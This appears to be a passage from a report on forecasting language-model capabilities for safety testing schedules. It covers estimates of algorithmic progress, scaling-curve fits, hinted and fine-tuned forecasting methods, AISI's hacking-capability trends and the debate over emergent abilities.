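Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that algorithmic progress cut the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 3 each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this alongside a guess of about 4x by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of 3x based on the falling price of using models. The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei's figure is a guess and the price-based one concerns the cost of running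 models, whereas a testing schedule needs an estimate for training compute. The range around the Epoch figure, recalculated with newer data, runs from 1.5x to 64x.

Ho and colleagues, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, published a new estimate in December 2025. Ordinary tests are useful for only a few years before models score close to 100%, so the researchers first put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. They assumed that

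score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases, and σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Models that took different tests become comparable as long as enough other models link the tests together.

They then related capability C to training compute F with the same kind of line as before, C = k · ln F + b. To find the slope k, they needed models that shared a recipe and differed only in compute. They had enough data for only three such families, all versions of Meta's Llama, with four models each. The average slope was 0.168, and among the most capable models the intercept b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

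This estimate depends on the slope from those twelve models. The Llama 2 family gives 4x a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20x. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is 1x (no progress) to 50x. A shallow slope produces a high estimate because, if extra compute adds little capability, a given rise in capability is equivalent to a large increase in compute. The researchers could not explain why the Llama 3.1 slope was so shallow, and they trusted it less than the others.

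Other estimates in the same paper differed. Following the models with the best recipes at each date, instead of the most capable models, gave 9x (with a range of 3x to 40x). Taking the slope from all models with known compute gave 2.7x or 3.5x, but newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so this approach attributes some of the gains from methods to compute. A regression on compute and release date gave 20x. Looking directly for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute gave results from 2x to 400x.

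Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thought that direct comparison deserved more weight. For each level on a widely used index of model ability, Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, drew a line through the models that had set a new low for the compute needed to reach that level. The weighted average of the slopes implied that the compute needed fell by about 60x a year, and the median implied 16x. Drawing also on earlier research, Scher estimated 20x a year overall, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. He argued that the Epoch team was wrong to reject direct comparison for lack of data when its own preferred method depended on twelve models.

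Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the Epoch paper, replied that the results were too erratic to rely on, with individual levels giving rates from about 2x to about 30,000x a year. He also suspected that the high average was due to Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute. Scher reran the analysis without them, and the average fell to 44x while the median stayed at 16x. Shah conceded the point about the two models and agreed that 3x was too low. He still expected the method to overestimate progress, partly because newer models are more likely to have been tuned to do well on the tests. Despite disagreeing about the method, the two made similar forecasts of how far the compute needed to match one Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, would fall over the following year. Scher's central forecast was a factor of 20, and Shah's was about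 13.

Scher's figures measure catch-up, which is how quickly other developers can match an existing model with less compute. These developers can train on the leading model's outputs, and they know that the goal is achievable. The rate of catch-up affects how long a dangerous ability stays confined to a few rich companies. At 20x a year, developers could match a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year later. But a frontier developer needs to know how fast its own next model will improve, and the catch-up rate is much weaker evidence of that.

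Based on all these estimates, the Epoch essay guesses about 10x a year for training as a whole, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, and acknowledges that the guess might be different on another day. The table shows what each estimate implies for a schedule if training compute keeps growing at 4.2x a year, an assumption taken from Anthropic's calculation to make the rows comparable.

| Estimate | Yearly gain from better methods | Doublings of effective compute a year | Days per doubling |
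|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch, 2024, pretraining only | 3x (1.5–64x) | 3.7 (2.7–8.1) | 100 (45–137) |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 8.4x (no range given) | 5.1 | 71 |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6x (1–50x) | 4.7 (2.1–7.7) | 78 (47–176) |
| Ho and colleagues, best recipes | 9x (3–40x) | 5.2 (3.7–7.4) | 70 (49–100) |
| Epoch AI essay | 10x (2–50x) | 5.4 (3.1–7.7) | 68 (47–119) |
| Scher, catch-up | 20x (2–200x) | 6.4 (3.1–9.7) | 57 (38–119) |

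Most of the central estimates are fairly close when converted into doublings, though they look far apart as multipliers. The uncertainty within each estimate is the bigger problem. By the main method of Ho and colleagues, a 2x rule could trigger anywhere between every seven weeks and every six months. A developer should be able to make a more precise estimate for its own models, because it knows exactly how much compute it used and can train small models with an old recipe for comparison, but an outsider checking whether the developer has kept to its schedule usually can't.

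### What strains the measure

Even a developer with perfect records has to assume that a better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper from the research group MIT FutureTech, suggests that the factor depends on scale. In a post introducing the paper, the group says that most of the past decade's efficiency gains came from innovations that help more as compute grows. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, the Transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. A developer that measured the gain on small models would have underestimated it for large ones. However, the group's experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and it projected the results five orders of magnitude further. Small tests can also overestimate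 gains. A researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 has described many improvements that look good at small scale and disappoint at large scale.

Reinforcement learning after pretraining poses a different problem. In this stage, a model attempts problems and the developer's software rewards successful attempts. Companies use it to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly 10x on some science and mathematics tests, but says too little public data exists on compute after pretraining to work out a trend. Adding the FLOP from both stages assumes that a FLOP is worth the same in each, and there is no reason why it should be. Part of the improvement also comes from the extra test-time compute that reasoning models use, which a count of training compute leaves out.

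Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, also makes the count misleading. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the compute. That looks like an efficiency gain of more than thirty times, but only because the count leaves out the teacher's compute. The gain also doesn't carry over to the frontier. If the strongest existing model took 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can produce a model of similar ability with less compute, but spending 10²⁵ FLOP on distillation won't match what ordinary training would achieve with thirty times as much. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate for this reason. Scher kept them in, which makes sense for measuring catch-up. Companies often don't reveal whether they used distillation, so outsiders can't reliably tell which models were distilled.

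Epoch researchers think OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. A developer counting raw FLOP would have recorded no doubling between them and had no reason to test. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, however, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scores 2.65. With their average slope, that difference is equivalent to 28 times more compute, or 4.8 doublings. With the Llama 2 slope it is about 16 times, or four doublings, and with the Llama 3.1 slope it is over 100 times. These conversions assume that OpenAI's models improve with compute at the same rate as Meta's, and they credit training with gains that partly come from longer reasoning at test time.

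Comparing a single pair of models can also give a very misleading estimate of progress. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Treating that difference as a month of progress would imply that compute efficiency improves by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, per year. More likely, xAI used compute less efficiently than OpenAI.

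### If AI speeds up the research

Most of these estimates describe a period when people did most of the research. If AI systems take over a large part of it, methods could improve much faster even with the same number of chips. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a research note that its publisher calls rough, treats a threefold speed-up as a dangerous capability in itself. At that speed, a company that had been halving its compute requirements every year would cut them by a factor of 8 every year.

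Tests on fixed dates would fall behind if methods began to improve faster. At Anthropic's historical rates, effective compute doubles about 2.6 times in six months, but it would double 5.6 times if methods improved three times as fast while compute grew as before. Forethought warns that companies may need to test more often as progress accelerates. It proposes that they measure progress in methods every two months and, unless they have strong protections in place, pause if they make three years' worth of progress in 18 months and AI is plausibly the reason. Because a sudden jump could happen too quickly for these measurements to give warning, Forethought also wants separate tests of whether AI can do research tasks on its own.

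A rule based on effective compute avoids this problem only if the company can measure the change. Public estimates are too imprecise for this, because a jump from 3x a year to 9x, which would double the pace, fits inside every range in the table above. A company's internal measurements need to be far more precise to provide a useful warning.

### Counting capability instead of compute

A developer has to test a model's abilities to work out its effective compute, so it could skip the conversion and base the trigger on a capability score. On Ho and colleagues' scale, doubling compute with an unchanged recipe adds about 0.12 units. The most capable models have gained about 0.55 units a year, so a rule to test after every 0.12 units would trigger roughly every eleven weeks. By Ho and colleagues' main estimate, a 2x rule would trigger about as often. Epoch AI continuously updates a version of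 the scale, called the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Such a rule would have required new tests before GPT-5, and it works whether an improvement comes from more compute, better data, distillation or reinforcement learning. The score is also closer to a measure of real work than FLOP is. It accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long they take skilled people. Anthropic has moved in this direction. Its July 2026 policy defines dramatic acceleration as a doubling in the rate of progress in "AI aggregate capabilities", compared with both the expected rate and the fastest rate the company has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.

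But a general score, like average loss, is a poor guide to any particular danger. Only one of the 38 tests, Cybench, is about hacking, and the researchers say the collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The weighting is partly arbitrary, since splitting one test into two similar ones doubles its influence. The scores also depend on prompts, tools and how long the model may reason, so a developer that tests carelessly will get a low score and delay the tests that might have exposed the problem.

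The score is also noisy over short periods. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but their method also raised a false alarm in 38% of the runs with no acceleration. They suggest using the method to prompt further investigation. A false alarm would do much more harm if it stopped a company's training than if it only led to an extra round of tests.

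Compute still has one advantage over capability scores, because a developer knows it in advance and can plan tests before a training run begins. Capability scores are available only after testing a model that already exists. A sensible developer would schedule full rounds of tests by compute, run inexpensive automated benchmarks between them, and bring the next full round forward if scores jump. The benchmarks should score hacking and biology separately, so that the average does not hide a large gain in one of them.

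## Projecting the next doubling from results at lower compute

A developer that has tested on schedule and counted its doublings of compute has a handful of scores from weaker models. To forecast from them, it has to choose which models to rely on, fit a curve to their scores, and extend the curve to the compute it plans to use.

### Which weaker models to test

Checkpoints of the run in progress are the obvious models to test at lower compute, because they share the final model's data and methods and require no extra training. But they come late, since the developer can't test a checkpoint at half the final compute until half of the training run is over.

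Checkpoints also distort the trend, because a model partway through its training schedule is weaker than one that has finished its schedule with the same compute. The final model will complete its schedule, so a trend fitted to checkpoints tends to underestimate its capabilities. A developer can reduce this error by copying each checkpoint and running a shortened version of the schedule's final phase on the copy before testing it.

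The balance between size and text causes a different error. An early checkpoint is a large model that has seen too little text for its size. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, worked out how much compute such an imbalance wastes. If r is the model's size divided by the best size for its compute, then

useful share of compute = Φ^(−1/α), with Φ = (γ · r^(−β) + β · r^γ) / (β + γ)

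Here β and γ describe how fast failures decline as model size and training text grow, and α = βγ/(β + γ). If β and γ are both 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, and the final model will have the ideal balance of size and text, then a checkpoint at half the compute performs like a balanced model with 96% of the checkpoint's compute. A checkpoint at an eighth performs like one with only 73%. Because the shortfall is larger for earlier checkpoints, the trend comes out too steep and the forecast too high. The unfinished final phase causes an error in the opposite direction, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel. If the developer is training a small model on far more text than the ideal, so that it needs less compute to run, the effect of the imbalance can reverse.

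Smaller finished models avoid both errors, and the developer can test them before the large run begins. But training three of them at an eighth, a quarter and a half of the planned compute would use seven eighths as much compute as the large run, so developers train far smaller ones. The forecast then has to span many doublings, starting from models that may fail every task.

A developer's earlier models already exist, and its testers have had time to bring out what they can do. However, these models differ from the planned one in data and methods as well as compute, so the developer has to convert their compute to effective compute before putting them on one curve, which adds uncertainty. Even a change of training text can move the trend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, compared two series of open models, OpenLLaMA V1 and V2, that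 differed only in their training text. V2 began to beat chance on the MMLU exam at a higher loss than V1, with loss measured on the same text for both.

The choice of common text can also matter. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared models trained on two collections of web text, RedPajama and C4. On a question-answering test, the RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when they measured loss on C4, but the C4 models did when they measured it on computer code.

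Plotting scores against loss instead of compute helps when the models were trained on the same data. Snell and colleagues found that models of different sizes with the same loss scored about equally on two benchmarks, even after fine-tuning, so they used checkpoints from a single run in place of separately trained models. An unfinished learning-rate schedule and a poor balance between model size and training data both raise a checkpoint's loss, so plotting against loss largely accounts for them.

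The developer also needs to forecast the final loss, which is the easier part. *Meta Models* (2026) added a statistical correction to a standard scaling law, fitted it to runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and forecast the loss of a run with 333 times as much compute. The forecast was off by 0.032 nats, the unit of loss when using natural logarithms. Without the correction, the scaling law was off by an average of 0.149 nats across seven large runs.

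### Fitting a logistic curve

A success rate can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so a straight line through a few scores will eventually give nonsense. The usual alternative is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped. It is a straight line in the log-odds, the logarithm of the success rate p divided by the failure rate 1 − p:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b · x

Here x = log₂(compute / planned compute), the number of doublings from the planned compute, so x is 0 for the planned model and −1 at half the compute. The intercept a is the log-odds at the planned compute, and the slope b is the gain in log-odds per doubling.

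Suppose a developer has 100 hacking tasks and tests models at an eighth, a quarter and half of the planned compute.

| Compute | x | Successes in 100 tasks | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth | −3 | 2 | −3.89 |
| One quarter | −2 | 4 | −3.18 |
| One half | −1 | 8 | −2.44 |

The log-odds rise by a little over 0.7 with each doubling. The values of a and b that make these results most likely are a = −1.72 and b = 0.73, so each doubling multiplies the odds of success by e^0.73, or about 2.1. At the planned compute, the fitted log-odds are −1.72, which is a success rate of about 15%. At twice the planned compute, they are −0.99, or about 27%. The curve reaches 50% at roughly five times the planned compute, which is about 2.4 doublings.

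These figures are less certain than they look because they come from only 14 successes. The standard 95% interval for the slope runs from about 0 to 1.5, so the data hardly rule out that extra compute makes no difference. The interval for the success rate is 5% to 39% at full compute and 5% to 73% at twice the planned compute. If the developer had set its capability threshold at 20% and looked only at the central forecast of 15%, it would miss a roughly 30% chance that the true rate is above the threshold.

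More tasks narrow the intervals, but slowly. With 1,000 tasks and the same percentages, the intervals are 11–21% at full compute and 17–41% at twice that. Good tests of dangerous capabilities are expensive to write and run, so a developer may not have 1,000 tasks. The intervals also treat every result as independent. If the developer uses the same tasks in every round, some of the luck cancels out when it compares rounds, but the tasks as a whole may still be easier or harder than the dangerous activity they represent.

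The intervals also depend on the logistic curve being the right one, and other curves fit the same three results. One is a power law for the negative logarithm of the success rate, similar to the one OpenAI used for GPT-4. Another doubles the success rate with every doubling of compute. All three curves match the measured rates to within about 0.2 percentage points, but their predictions diverge at higher compute.

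| Curve | Planned compute | Twice planned | Four times planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 13% | 19% | 27% |
| Logistic | 15% | 27% | 43% |
| Doubling success rate | 16% | 32% | 64% |

The choice of curve matters much less than the small number of successes when forecasting one doubling beyond the last test. At three doublings, the choice changes the forecast by more than a factor of two, and testing more tasks at low compute would do little to show which curve is right unless the developer tested a great many. This is a good reason to refit the curve after every round and to give little weight to forecasts more than a doubling or two ahead.

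### When every weak model fails

The example included a few successes from which to estimate a slope. If a model fails all 100 tasks, its true success rate could still be nearly 3%, since a model with a 3% success rate would fail them all about 5% of the time. Three such rounds in a row are not enough to estimate a slope. Suppose the last of the three is run at half the full compute, where the true success rate is 1%. The rate at full compute would be about 2% with a slope of 0.73 and about 17% with a slope of 3. Three rounds without a success would be unsurprising in either case, with a chance of about 18% for the lower slope and 35% for the higher one.

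A first success after several zeros can be even more misleading. If the three rounds give 0, 0 and 2 successes, the best-fitting logistic curve is infinitely steep, so software will report a very large slope and project a success rate of nearly 100%. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) saw this kind of error when they fitted a logistic curve to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a mathematics competition. The curve projected a score close to 100% for the largest model, which actually scored 12%.

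One remedy is to give credit for partial progress. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests frontier models, runs a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* charts the average number of steps each model completes, so two models that never finish the attack can still have different scores. But a model may get better at the early steps without getting closer to solving a later one that blocks it. The steps must also be ones a real attack requires.

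A finer measure is the probability that a model gives to a known correct solution, which is above zero even if the model never produces that solution. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this probability had a stable relationship with success on school mathematics problems. They could estimate the relationship from models that used about 100,000 times less compute than the largest one, but it predicted the largest model's score only about as well as compute did. To use it before training a model, a developer would also have to forecast the probability.

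The evidence on very weak models is less encouraging. Van Adrichem and colleagues took seven models that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and ranked them by how well they predicted the reference solutions. This ranking matched the models' true order no better than chance. On AIME, the method did somewhat better, but still worse than ranking the models on a couple of attempts at each problem.

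Multiple-choice scores are even harder to forecast, which *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* attributes to the wrong options. A model gets a question right if it gives the correct option more probability than any other. The correct option's probability can rise steadily while a wrong option's rises faster, so a forecaster has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options too. A developer that wants forecastable tests should probably avoid multiple choice where it can.

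### Making the task easier for weak models

Snell and colleagues instead fine-tuned the weak models on the task itself. They found that fine-tuned models begin to succeed at a lower level of general ability than models that get only a few examples in the prompt, and that more fine-tuning data lowers that level further. A developer can measure this shift in weak models and extrapolate back to the level at which a model without fine-tuning would begin to succeed.

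They described each set of scores with a line that is flat at first and then rises:

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's loss, B is the score from guessing, A is how steeply scores rise afterwards, and E is the loss at which success begins. They then fitted a formula for how E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k · (log D)^s + c

where k, s and c are fitted numbers. To get the forecast for ordinary use, they set D to the handful of examples in a normal prompt.

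To test this, they fitted the formula to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model that scored at or near chance, and used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models to find where success began. On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 nats of the true starting point. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. It gave a successful forecast from models with 4.3 times less compute on MMLU and 3.9 times less on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems. The figures were only 1.9 times on a common-sense test and 2.3 times on a grammar test.

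That is two doublings of warning at best and about one at worst. A developer that tests at every doubling could use that warning, but one that waits for a sixfold increase would often pass the point where success begins before the method could predict it. The tolerance of 0.1 nats is also fairly generous. Snell and colleagues applied their method to Meta's LLaMA 2 models on APPS, a hard programming test on which even the 70-billion-parameter version solved almost nothing. They forecast that success would begin about 0.15 nats further on, which they estimated would take a model with 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. At that rate, 0.1 nats is nearly a factor of three in model size. Nobody could check the APPS forecast, because Meta had released no larger LLaMA 2 model.

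The method predicts when a model will start to succeed at a task, but not how good it will become. It also needs training examples of the task, so for dangerous tasks it requires assembling hazardous data and making a model better at those tasks. Snell and colleagues add that fine-tuning may work less well when a task combines many different skills, as agents' tasks often do. Many tasks that worry developers, such as breaking into a company's network, are of this kind.

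van Adrichem and colleagues left the models alone and made the problems easier instead. They gave each model part of a worked solution as a hint, by showing it the beginning of the solution or by hiding some of the words. Models that solved nothing unaided could then solve some problems, and their scores rose smoothly as the hints grew. In its simplest form, the formula they fitted adds one term to the logistic curve:

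ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b · x + c · H

The developer estimates b from the results with hints, then sets H, the amount of help, to zero to forecast how a larger model will do without hints. This works only if doubling compute raises the log-odds by the same amount at every level of help, and the data fit that assumption better for some models and benchmarks than for others. The full formula also has a floor and a ceiling.

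Across several model families and three benchmarks, the method reduced the median error in forecasts of the largest model's score to 4.3 percentage points, from 21 with ordinary curves. The best evidence comes from Delphi, a series of open models trained with a single recipe. The researchers used models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP to forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute. Their forecast was within 3 points of the actual score of 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low when they added models with up to a tenth of the target's compute. In a safety test, an underestimate would be the dangerous kind of error.

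For the Delphi forecast, the researchers used a third kind of hint. They let a stronger model, which could see the solution, influence each token that the weaker model wrote. Worked solutions alone helped the weakest models little; they scored at most 12% even when given the whole solution. The researchers also trained several copies of most of the models from different random starting points and averaged the results. This gave a mean error of 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 points when they used only one copy of each model. A developer that trains a single small model at each size could therefore easily mistake random variation for a trend.

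Frontier developers would have some trouble copying this method. The stronger model has to share a vocabulary with the weaker one, and the forecasts were poor when the researchers used two models from the same family. The hints also require verified solutions. For a biological weapons test, that would mean writing out working instructions, which a developer might sensibly refuse to do. Hacking is more promising, because a tester could replay the first part of a successful attack and let the model continue from there. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest this kind of hint but have not tried it.

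Their headline figures also leave out pairs of model families and benchmarks where even the largest model scored zero, on the grounds that these are trivial to forecast. That is true for a method that always predicts failure, but a method built to find hidden progress might raise false alarms on these pairs, which the headline figures would then miss.

### How well past forecasts have done

The best-known success is still OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 in 2023, which spanned about ten doublings and is also one of the few that a developer made before it knew the answer. OpenAI sorted all but the hardest HumanEval problems into six groups by difficulty, and fitted

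−mean of log(pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

where C is training compute, and α and k are positive numbers. It published a chart for the third-easiest group and described the accuracy for the others in words.

This formula forecasts the average logarithm of a model's success rates on individual problems, not the share of problems it solves. If a model solves one problem every time and another 1% of the time, its average success rate is about 50%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 10%. A developer whose threshold was a 50% success rate would have to translate the forecast into an average success rate before using it.

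OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 reversed a downward trend on a reasoning task called Hindsight Neglect, where larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones. A logistic curve fitted to the earlier models would have had a negative slope and predicted that GPT-4 would do badly. If the task had measured a dangerous capability, the developer would have felt safer after testing each larger model before GPT-4.

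Researchers who studied many benchmarks at once have found that forecasts work much better once models have begun to succeed. Snell and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Owen as one of several that made accurate forecasts in that range. Ho and colleagues cite the same study for the claims that benchmark scores roughly follow an S-curve as compute grows and that forecasting is especially hard before the steep part begins. Most developers who want early warning of a dangerous capability are testing models that are still on the early, flat part of the curve.

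Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 benchmark tasks from an earlier study of how scores depend on loss, and judged that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores either fell as models improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to read, or showed no trend. The pattern also depended on how researchers ran the test. One test of common sense gave an irregular curve in one study and a clean one in another, although both studies included models trained on the same text.

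The 39% figure probably somewhat overstates the problem for a logistic forecast. Lourie and colleagues were checking for a simple relationship that becomes a straight line when the loss is transformed, so they counted sudden S-shaped jumps as failures. A logistic curve can describe such a jump, but only once the jump has started. In one case, the trend seemed to be missing because one study's models covered too narrow a range of loss. Still, a developer can't assume that a new test will scale smoothly, and the safest way to find out is to run it on older models first.

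Schaeffer and colleagues measured how far ahead a forecast can reach. They used Pythia, a family of eight open models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, and tested up to eight checkpoints of each on 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from a harder mathematics benchmark. They then pretended not to know the result for the most expensive model, which took about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and tried to predict it from cheaper ones with

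−log(success rate) = E₀ + C₀ / C^α

where E₀ is a floor. They repeated this with different limits on how much compute the cheaper models could have.

On GSM8K, the forecasts were useful when the largest model in the fit was within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute, or six to seven doublings. Beyond that range, the errors grew and the fitted numbers became unstable. Within it, the error settled at about 10% of the negative logarithm of the solve rate. For a model that solves 10% of the problems, this means a forecast between about 8% and 13%, which is accurate enough for most safety decisions. The range shrank to about one and a half orders of magnitude when the researchers counted a problem as solved if any of 10,000 attempts succeeded.

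The Pythia result extrapolates across two orders of magnitude of compute. That is far more than the factor of four that Snell and colleagues managed, but they had the harder problem of predicting from models that performed at chance. It is less than OpenAI's factor of a thousand, but OpenAI could choose problems that its small models already solved sometimes. The Pythia result also comes from one small family of models, and it includes the errors introduced by using checkpoints in place of finished models. Because it is a backtest, the researchers already had the answer and could have settled on a formula that happened to work. This is less of a worry here because the three formulas they tried predicted about equally well.

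### AISI's cyber trend

The most closely watched forecasts of hacking ability extend a trend over time instead of compute. AISI measures models' time horizons on its hacking tasks at an 80% success rate. In November 2025, it estimated that these horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend implied. AISI says it is unclear whether they are part of a new, faster trend or one-off exceptions.

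Revising the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 months raises the projected task length after a year from 2.8 to 5.9 times the starting length. The February estimate had looked stable, since leaving out any single model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but the next models still broke the trend. This check shows that no single past model is responsible for the result, but it can't show that the next one will follow the same curve. AISI calls its curve an imperfect model and says it is not a prediction.

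Other estimates show a similar acceleration. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, put the doubling time for hacking at 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. AISI calculates from METR's data that the length of software tasks models can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. These estimates use largely the same method, so they support each other less than independent measurements would.

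In AISI's newest results, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six of the tasks that take experts eight hours or more. A perfect score gives as little information about a slope as a score of zero, so AISI can't tell how long a task would have to be before the model started to fail. To keep results comparable over the years, AISI also allowed each model only 2.5 million tokens per task, so the trend understates what the models can do with more.

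A trend over time combines the effects of bigger training runs, better methods and everything else that changed between releases. A government can use it to estimate when attackers might have a certain ability, but a developer that plans to train its next model with four times the compute needs a trend over compute to predict the result. Dividing one trend by the other gives a rough conversion between time and compute. Anthropic's 2024 figures imply that effective compute doubles every 71 days, so 4.7 months is about two doublings, assuming the models AISI tested improved at the industry's average pace.

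Even forecasts based on calendar time can miss changes within a single model. After its first report on Mythos Preview, AISI tested a newer checkpoint of the model. The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack that no model had solved before, in 3 out of 10 attempts.

The compute-based forecasts described here predicted results on programming exercises, mathematics problems and exam questions, not dangerous capabilities. AISI does measure hacking, but it extends its trend over time rather than compute. Van Adrichem and colleagues leave safety tests to future work. Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that evaluators could gain confidence in their forecasts by building a track record, but that none existed. They added that there may not be many more generations of models in which to build one before models become dangerous, and that new methods could still make the forecasts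 wrong.

A developer could start by running its current hacking tests on its old checkpoints and checking whether the earlier results would have predicted the later ones. It could then publish a forecast for its next model before testing it. OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before large training runs began, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. Until developers check forecasts this way for hacking and biology, they will have to guess how much larger their forecast errors are on those tasks than on school mathematics.

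## When abilities jump instead of growing steadily

Extrapolating from weaker models' scores assumes that an ability will keep growing at a similar pace, but some abilities don't seem to. If a dangerous ability goes from absent to reliable within one doubling of compute, a developer that tests at every doubling will see no sign of it in one round and find it already reliable in the next.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

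*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. As training compute increases, scores on such a task stay near random guessing up to some point and then climb well above it. The paper collects dozens of examples from earlier work. For example, GPT-3 models began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, but managed four- and five-digit numbers only at 3 × 10²³.

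One case shows that flat results at lower compute can mislead. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, later beat chance without the changes they had suggested.

Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. Their results are much weaker evidence that abilities can't be predicted one doubling ahead, because the models they compared were far apart in training compute. GPT-3's two largest versions differ by a factor of about 13, which is nearly four doublings. An ability could grow steadily across that gap and still look like a jump on the plot.

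Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and p rises smoothly as models grow. If the answer has L tokens and the test gives credit only when all of them are right, then

success rate ≈ p^L

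For a long answer, this stays close to zero until p is fairly high, and then climbs quickly.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from how models are tested. Four GPT-3 models were given two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. Their scores jumped when only fully correct answers counted, but improved smoothly when scoring was based on the number of wrong tokens. Testing on many more problems also showed that small models that had seemed unable to do the tasks occasionally succeeded, and more often than chance.

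Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests that supplied many of the original examples. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed there appeared under just two scoring methods. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model gives the correct multiple-choice option the highest probability. When the three researchers rescored Google's LaMDA models on multiple-choice questions with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer, the jumps disappeared. They also created jumps on purpose in image models by choosing a harsh enough score.

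This is strong evidence that many reported jumps were artefacts, but like the original claim, it relies on a few models of widely spaced sizes. The four GPT-3 models range from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, so a smooth line through their results can't rule out a sudden change between two of them.

Some jumps remain even with continuous scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested saved checkpoints on MMLU and a similar exam, C-Eval. Both the Brier score and the probability of the correct answer began to improve only after the model's general loss had fallen below a certain level. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also reports that continuous scores smooth out some jumps and leave others. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, Barez, Wu and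 colleagues agree, and consider it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model.

### When every step has to work

Even if every jump came from how tests are scored, the safety problem would remain, because real harm is often all-or-nothing. An attacker who completes nine steps of a ten-step intrusion but fails the last does not get the data. Partial-credit tests are better for forecasting, but the harm ultimately depends on how often the whole attack works.

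Suppose each of the ten steps has the same error rate and errors are independent. The attack then succeeds with probability (1 − error rate)¹⁰. If a doubling of compute cuts the error rate from 20% to 18%, the success rate rises from about 11% to 14%. If it halves the error rate from 40% to 20%, the success rate rises from about 0.6% to 11%, an eighteenfold increase.

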